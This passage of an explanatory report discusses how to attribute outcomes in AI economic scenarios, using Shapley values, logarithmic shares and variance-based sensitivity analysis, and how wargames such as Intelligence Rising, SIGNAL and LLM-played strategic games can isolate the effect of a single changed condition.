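| ***m*, *d*, *a*** | 0.018 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| ***m*, *a*, *d*** | 0.018 | 0.160 | 0.050 |
| ***d*, *m*, *a*** | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.150 |
| ***d*, *a*, *m*** | 0.144 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| ***a*, *m*, *d*** | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| ***a*, *d*, *m*** | 0.144 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| **Average** | **0.071** | **0.082** | **0.075** |

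The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which several players produce something together. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method to economists whose models combine several inputs in a nonlinear way. The method treats each input as a player and divides the outcome among the inputs. Here it attributes 31 percent of the gap to affected tasks, 36 percent to diffusion and 33 percent to the gain per task.

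Climate scientists arrived at the same formula while dividing the warmth of the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, among carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation. *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for three factors, averaging over all the orders gives the same result as splitting each interaction equally among the factors involved. For affected tasks, *m*'s share is the 0.018 from changing *m* alone, plus half of its interactions with *d* (0.036) and *a* (0.030), plus a third of the three-way interaction, which again totals 0.071.

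Another way to divide the gap is to use logarithms. The product is 20 times as large in the extreme case, because affected tasks rise 2.5-fold, diffusion threefold and the gain per task 2.67-fold. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of 20. The shares are about 31 percent for affected tasks, 37 percent for diffusion and 33 percent for the gain per task, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

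These shares are almost the same as the Shapley shares, although calculating them with logarithms requires no averaging. On a logarithmic scale, tripling diffusion has the same effect whatever the other factors are. So the interactions that made up 73 percent of the gap vanish if we ask why the product is 20 times as large instead of why it is 0.228 larger.

### A convention for sharing credit

Audoly and colleagues describe the Shapley method as the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total and must not depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. An input that never affects the outcome must have a contribution of zero. If an outcome is the sum of two others, each input's contribution to it must be the sum of that input's contributions to the two. The logarithmic shares fail the last condition. Lunt and colleagues start from a slightly different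 list of conditions and find more than one method that meets all of them. The shares therefore depend partly on which conditions someone considers fair.

None of these methods identifies a unique cause. If people never used AI, diffusion would be zero and so would the product, however capable AI was. A zero in either of the other two factors would have the same effect. No distinct share of the product therefore comes from diffusion, just as no distinct share of a field's area comes from its length. *Interactions and computer experiments*, a statistical study of such methods, likewise finds that no single method can correctly identify what produces the interactions in a model.

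The shares also depend on the values Korinek and colleagues chose. Diffusion has the largest share because they tripled it while raising affected tasks only 2.5-fold. If diffusion in the extreme scenario reached 0.4 instead of 0.6, its logarithmic share would fall from 37 to 27 percent, even though the economy would work the same way.

Diffusion's Shapley value of 0.082 is an average, so it is of little use to a government that can influence only diffusion. The government needs to know the effect in the scenario it expects: tripling diffusion would add 0.024 in the modest scenario, and cutting diffusion to 0.2 would remove 0.160 in the extreme one.

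The averaging also includes scenarios that may be implausible, such as one in which AI more than doubles productivity and affects half of all work, yet people use it in only a fifth of the cases where they could. Anthropic expects the extreme scenario to require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Self-improvement could increase both the affected tasks and the gain per task, and probably the automation share too. If so, a cause that isn't one of the model's parameters would explain most of the gap, and dividing the gap among *m*, *d* and *a* would hide it.

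### The case against one-at-a-time analysis

Statisticians have long warned modelers about this problem. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is an inefficient way to explore a model. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) restate the proof in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*.

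If a model has three uncertain inputs, every combination of their values is a point in a cube. A modeler who starts at the center and moves one input at a time to its highest and lowest values reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. The points tested all lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the space, so almost all of it is left unexplored.

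Korinek's modest case is at a corner of the parameter space rather than the center, but changing one factor at a time from there still covers only four of the eight combinations.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why modelers keep changing one input at a time. Modelers feel comfortable near their baseline, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together. A change in the result is also easy to interpret, since only one input can have caused it. Finally, varying every input may reveal that a project could produce anything from a large loss to a large gain, which its sponsor may not want to hear. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models used to value investments, reports that the practice persists.

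The recommended alternative is to vary all the parameters together and measure how much of the variance in the result each one explains. This reference's calculation assumes that each of Korinek's three pace parameters is equally likely to take its modest or its extreme value, independently of the others. Diffusion alone then explains 32 percent of the variance in the product, the gain per task 26 percent, and affected tasks 23 percent. Interactions explain the remaining 18 percent or so, far less than the 73 percent they contribute to the gap above the modest case. Their share is smaller because this method averages each parameter's effect over all values of the others, so much of what counted as interaction when measured from the modest case now counts as part of the parameter's own effect.

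Modelers have less excuse than story writers for changing only one thing at a time, because a computer can easily run thousands of versions of an economic model.

### Why unemployment is harder to divide

The calculation so far covers productivity, which depends only on the three pace parameters. Unemployment also depends on the four disruptiveness parameters, and Korinek and colleagues change all seven from one scenario to the next. The unemployment rate is 8 percentage points higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Because pace and disruptiveness change together, as they do between the diagonal cells of a two-axis matrix, the two published results aren't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from faster AI and how much from more disruptive AI.

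Part of the answer follows from the model's formula for how many cognitive jobs disappear once workers have had time to move. The table, also this reference's own calculation, shows the share of cognitive jobs lost when the two scenarios' values for pace are combined with their values for automation and new tasks.

| | Modest automation and new tasks | Extreme automation and no new tasks |
|---|---|---|
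| **Modest pace** | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| **Extreme pace** | 8.6% | 23.4% |

Greater disruptiveness removes an extra 1.5 percent of cognitive jobs if AI advances slowly and almost 15 percent if it advances quickly. More than half of the difference between the top left and bottom right cells comes from the interaction between pace and disruptiveness. The Shapley method would assign about 14 points of the difference to pace and 8 to disruptiveness, but those figures are a poor guide to the two scenarios in which only one of them changes.

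Lost jobs turn into unemployment only if people can't find new ones quickly enough. In the model, companies don't replace workers who quit jobs that are no longer needed, and they lay people off only if jobs disappear faster than workers quit. In normal times, about 0.6 percent of cognitive workers quit each month. In the modest scenario, cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent over three and a half years, so ordinary quits are more than enough to account for the decline. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5 percent, and companies lay workers off.

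The changes in the two search parameters also have opposite effects on unemployment. From the modest to the extreme scenario, it becomes harder for cognitive workers to find jobs in other occupations, which raises unemployment, but those occupations advertise new jobs five times as fast, which reduces it. So even "disruptiveness" isn't a single cause that grows steadily from one scenario to the next.

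In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and job search, and also make capital scarcer. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. With equally scarce capital, the ordinary substantial scenario raises GDP by 6.4 percent, and its published figures imply a loss of about 1.4 percent for workers. In this comparison, the more disruptive values barely change GDP but roughly triple workers' losses. The footnote gives no unemployment rate.

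### Constants that decide the outcome

Korinek and colleagues also test two of the numbers they hold constant across the scenarios. One is how much the supply of capital, such as computers and buildings, responds to its rental price. Their main assumption is that a 1 percent rise in the price increases supply by 3 percent. If supply rose by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would shrink from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent below its no-AI level instead of nearly 10 percent above it. With an unlimited supply, GDP would be 43 percent above its no-AI level and the average wage 30 percent above.

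The other is wage rigidity. When AI reduces the demand for cognitive work, employers can cut pay or cut jobs. Under the main value, half of the necessary adjustment in relative pay happens within a year.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Wages adjust at once | Half in one year (main value) | Half in about seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive wage, compared with no AI** | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
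| **Cognitive unemployment** | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| **Overall unemployment** | 3.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |

If wages adjust immediately, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario is lower than in the economy without AI. Cognitive workers keep nearly all their jobs but earn 42 percent less. The scenario's mass unemployment therefore depends on wages adjusting slowly as well as on AI. Wage rigidity is the same in all three scenarios, so it can't explain why they differ, but a factor held constant may still determine whether a difference appears.

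Both tests change one constant and leave the other at its main value. The footnote on mixed scenarios is a partial exception because it combines scarce capital with greater disruptiveness.

### Similar results from different expectations

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, and whether it would work alone. They also asked how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They converted the answers into five of the model's parameters rather than asking for forecasts of GDP.

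They ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five items. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

The median answers produce this result with different parameter values. People expect AI to affect more work than in the substantial scenario (0.44 instead of 0.30) but to do less of that work alone (0.47 instead of 0.75). A forecaster who agrees with the public about GDP may therefore disagree with it about what AI will be like. Some of the agreement with the substantial scenario also arises because the survey didn't cover every parameter, and Korinek and colleagues took the remaining values from that scenario.

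The wording of the questions also affects the estimates. Cognitive workers' median answers to the list of tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but their median answer was 27 percent when the question was about their own working hours. Applying the lower figure to all cognitive jobs would make *m* about 0.17, less than in the modest scenario.

### Omissions that don't cancel out

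The model leaves out catastrophic risks, business cycles, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. In the model, job losses don't reduce demand through lower spending, so layoffs can't cause further layoffs. Anthropic adds that the model omits policy responses and the extra demand from building datacenters.

The model includes only a weak version of the feedback that drives *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the model, research raises general productivity but doesn't make AI more capable. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their innovation effects a likely lower bound, and count any gains from self-improving AI as part of the gain per task. The model can therefore estimate what very capable AI would do to the economy, but not whether such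 AI will exist by 2030.

According to Anthropic, some economists who read a draft saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all.

Leaving out government policy matters when comparing the scenarios because policy would not affect them all equally. A government has little reason to act when unemployment is 3.9 percent, but at 11.9 percent it might tax automation, subsidize jobs or restrict what AI may do. Any of these could change diffusion or the automation share, which the extreme scenario fixes in advance.

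## Wargames: one opening repeated with one condition changed

A story can turn out differently from the same starting conditions, whereas an economic model always gives the same answer for the same numbers. Veld thought the deal over space could plausibly hold or collapse, and had to pick one outcome. Suppose a treaty has a 50% chance of happening, whether the leading AI company is far ahead or only just ahead. If a writer tells one story about each case, half the time only one of the two stories will contain a treaty. Readers would then attribute the difference to the size of the lead, although it had no effect. A second writer with different instincts would add more variation.

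In a wargame, several people make the choices that a writer would otherwise make alone, and the designers can repeat the same opening with new players. The spread of outcomes across these games shows how much depends on chance and on who is playing. Designers can then judge whether a change to the opening affects the outcome more than those two factors do.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

Players in a tabletop exercise take the roles of governments and companies. They decide what their organization does, and an adjudicator decides what happens as a result. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, which is about competition to build advanced AI.

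The game usually has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among future AI capabilities. All teams commit before they learn what the others chose, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results using dice, each team's budget, and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

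In a wargame, the Chinese government might try to steal Alphabet's research, with a dice roll deciding whether it succeeds. If it does, the next turn starts with a much closer race. Near the end, another roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe, so two groups that make identical decisions can get opposite endings.

Kokotajlo says that events like Veld's treaty ending happen "quite often" in the AI Futures Project's own exercises but gives no count, so the phrase could mean three games in ten or six in ten.

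### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that three facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours.

| Pattern | How often the facilitators saw it |
|---|---|
| **Companies race each other when all research is public** | Almost always |
| **Governments race through companies they support** | In most games |
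| **China seizes Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power** | In about a third of the most recent games |
| **The runner-up attacks to stop the leader** | In "quite a few" games |
| **Someone breaks an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly** | Usually, in the few games with such an agreement |
| **A team delays the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns** | Never, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game |

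Most of these frequencies come from memory. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the games. For the study, a colleague who had not run any games gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. Each facilitator then listed what had recurred, and together the three sorted the items into groups. They had designed the game and regularly exchanged lessons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

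### A recurring pattern is not a measured effect

The last row of the table is surprising because many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. Every game included competition, so we can't tell from these games whether it makes even cautious people reckless. The players may instead have wanted to see what the AI would do before the session ended. Facilitators could test the effect of competition by running the same opening without a serious rival.

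The designers also built some patterns into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Their observation that governments usually fall behind is therefore partly a premise, like the crisis that brings countries together in CFG's Diplomacy scenario.

They also report that good outcomes almost always required coordination. Here, some games included coordination and others didn't, but the players chose whether to cooperate. A cautious group may sign an agreement and also spend more on safety, the same selection problem that affects the treaty in *AI 2040*. To measure what an agreement does, facilitators could toss a coin before each game and, on heads, start with an inspection system that both governments have already accepted.

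### Three treaties in ten games, or six

Suppose the designers of an AI wargame run ten games in which the leading company is nine months ahead and ten in which it is one month ahead. They assign the lead at random and keep the rest of the opening the same. Three of the games with the nine-month lead end in a treaty, compared with six of those with the one-month lead. This doubling looks like strong evidence that a close race encourages treaties.

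Fisher's exact test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce such a result. If the lead made no difference, the same nine games would have ended in treaties whichever condition they were in, and the draw only divided the 20 games into two groups of ten. There are 184,756 ways to divide them. The baseline group gets three treaties or fewer in 34,166 of these, or 18 percent. Including equally large gaps in the other direction raises the figure to 37 percent. Researchers conventionally want less than 5 percent before they rule out chance.

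The best estimate is still that a close race raises the chance of a treaty by 30 percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by Newcombe's method, runs from a 12-point decrease to a 60-point increase, so the games don't establish whether a close race makes treaties more likely, less likely or neither.

Concluding that the lead doesn't matter would be just as wrong. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, an experiment with ten games per condition would find a difference significant at the 5 percent level only about one time in eight. The table shows roughly how many games would raise that chance to 80 percent.

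| True treaty rate in the baseline | True rate in the altered games | Games needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 50 |
| 30% | 50% | 100 |
| 30% | 40% | 375 |

Even the first row requires 100 games in total. At the pace of Intelligence Rising, that would take more than 450 hours of play spread over about nine years. Most groups that run long exercises with busy experts can therefore detect only enormous effects, and they need a shorter game to detect smaller ones.

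### SIGNAL: 425 games about nuclear weapons

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two national laboratories built such a game, called SIGNAL. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it to study whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think such weapons deter attacks, while others fear leaders would find them easier to use.

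Three players run invented countries on an online map for five rounds. They score points by building infrastructure, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the countries, Green and Purple, have nuclear weapons. In 209 control games, their only nuclear weapons were high-yield ones, each of which permanently destroys six spaces. In 216 treatment games, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one space, and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Conventional forces were the same in both conditions. According to Lakkaraju (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations*, the designers minimized chance and used no adjudicator.

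The outcome was whether anyone used a nuclear weapon of any kind. The published estimates imply that someone did in about 73 percent of games under both conditions. The extra weapons raised the odds by only 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. But even with 425 games, the results are consistent with a real effect of up to about eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

Players knew the game would end after the fifth round, so they could use a nuclear weapon in that round without suffering retaliation. This may have hidden part of the extra weapons' effect. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the last round, the odds of nuclear use were 24 percent higher with the extra weapons, though this difference too could easily be due to chance.

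They also put a similar question to 208 survey respondents, who advised a leader through three crises and could recommend as many actions as they liked. Here the extra weapons had a large effect. The estimates imply that they raised the share of respondents recommending nuclear use at some point from about 33 to 64 percent.

Part of that increase may come from the survey's design, since people offered three kinds of nuclear weapon have more ways to recommend one than people offered a single kind. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the share rose from about 9 to 15 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Anyone who had run only the survey would have been much more confident that the smaller weapons are dangerous.

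### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

SIGNAL's players included students and online workers. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats surrounded a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan.

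The researchers randomly varied three conditions. In the first move, they told teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was either accurate or inaccurate, and that its crew had either a lot of training or little. In the second move, China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. The researchers recorded which of 21 possible actions the teams chose, from diplomacy to an invasion. China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

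Between the two moves, the president uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfires and kills Chinese militia members. Every team therefore faces the same crisis in the second move, whatever it decided in the first, which makes the effect of China's posture easier to isolate. The fixed accident also removes most of what a scenario writer would want to follow, because a cautious team can't prevent it.

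Finding no effect from accuracy or training is weak evidence that neither matters. Team members decide together, so the sample is 48 teams, not 214 people, and each half of a comparison has about 24 teams. Even if accuracy had raised the share of teams choosing some action from 30 to 60 percent, a comparison of that size would have detected the increase less than half the time.

Lamparth and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the game. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices. These models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

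### Repeating games with AI players

Newer studies use AI players largely because their games are easy to repeat. Repetition is also necessary because models can be inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt or running it again changed the models' decisions. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes running each of its short descriptions of a possible military intervention 100 times. It argues that games between humans and AIs can't be run often enough to isolate individual factors, and that long games between AIs become too complicated.

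In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one condition at a time in a simple game. Two AIs repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how many rounds there will be. The best result for an AI is to attack while the other does nothing, and the worst is to be the only one attacked. Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, each played 20 games per condition.

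| Condition | Games ending in war, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 65% |
| **Three AIs instead of two** | 81.3% |
| **The AIs know there are exactly ten rounds** | 100% |
| **The AIs can send public messages** | 42.5% |

The third condition isolates a single change unusually well. Every game in the study had a ten-round limit, so only the AIs' knowledge of it differed. The result also supports the worry about SIGNAL's last round, since players who know when a game ends may behave differently.

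Adding a third AI is a less clean change, because it also adds a third possible attacker, and one attack is enough to start a war. If two AIs attack independently and equally often, a 65 percent chance of war means that each attacks about 41 percent of the time. A third AI that attacked just as often would raise the chance of war to 79 percent, close to the 81 percent that Chupilkin found. The extra attacker probably explains less of the increase than this calculation suggests, because some models attacked much more often than others. Still, the higher rate doesn't by itself show that having more rivals makes each AI more aggressive.

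Competition had no consistent effect in a game closer to *AI 2027*. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AIs run companies that choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but the winner may lose everything. In the riskiest version, a winner that always chose unsafe development has a 90 percent chance of losing everything. In races with three to five companies, the pattern of unsafe choices depended on which model was playing.

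Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoff. Changing the labels for the two choices could change how a model played, even though the rules stayed the same. A difference between two conditions might therefore come from their wording.

A thousand games with one model can measure that model's behavior precisely, but they can't show whether a government would behave the same way. Chupilkin doesn't claim that his results apply directly to states.

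### Can games stand in for real decisions?

Players are not real leaders, and nobody dies if they make a mistake. Western players of Intelligence Rising were less comfortable playing China, and even Americans found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president. Because the same unrealistic players appear in both conditions, their faults may cancel out when designers compare the two, but only if the faults matter equally in both. For example, if players fear nuclear retaliation less than a president would, the game may not show a deterrent effect that depends on that fear.

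In SIGNAL, games with more educated or expert players had much the same rate of nuclear use as other games. This is some evidence that players' education and expertise make little difference, but none of those players had ever had to decide whether to launch a real weapon.

A second objection is that adjudicators impose their own theory of the world. If a facilitator believes that treaties usually fail, treaties will fail often in that facilitator's games. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how much the method of adjudication matters, using 378 actions from nine games with scripted players. Every die roll stayed the same, and only the way the adjudicator set the score needed for success changed. Running the same AI judge a second time reversed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when the judge could adjust a score from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the score freely.

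Totals can hide such reversals. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals canceled out. In a game with live players, each reversal could have changed what they did next.

Designers can limit the problem by using fixed rules, rotating adjudicators and recording the reason for each ruling. They can also avoid telling the adjudicator which condition they are testing, unless the change itself reveals it. SIGNAL avoided adjudicators, but its players could choose only from the actions in the rules. Players of Intelligence Rising can propose anything, including a treaty the designers never considered, so an adjudicator has to decide whether it works.

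Groups also learn between games. Over the years, players of Intelligence Rising came to know more about AI risk, and the facilitators adjusted how they ran it. If designers held all their baseline games in 2023 and all the altered ones in 2026, the second set might produce more treaties because people had read more about treaties. Randomly assigning each new group to a condition, and running both conditions over the same months, would spread that learning across both. If the same ten people play twice, counting the two games as independent samples makes the evidence look stronger than it is.
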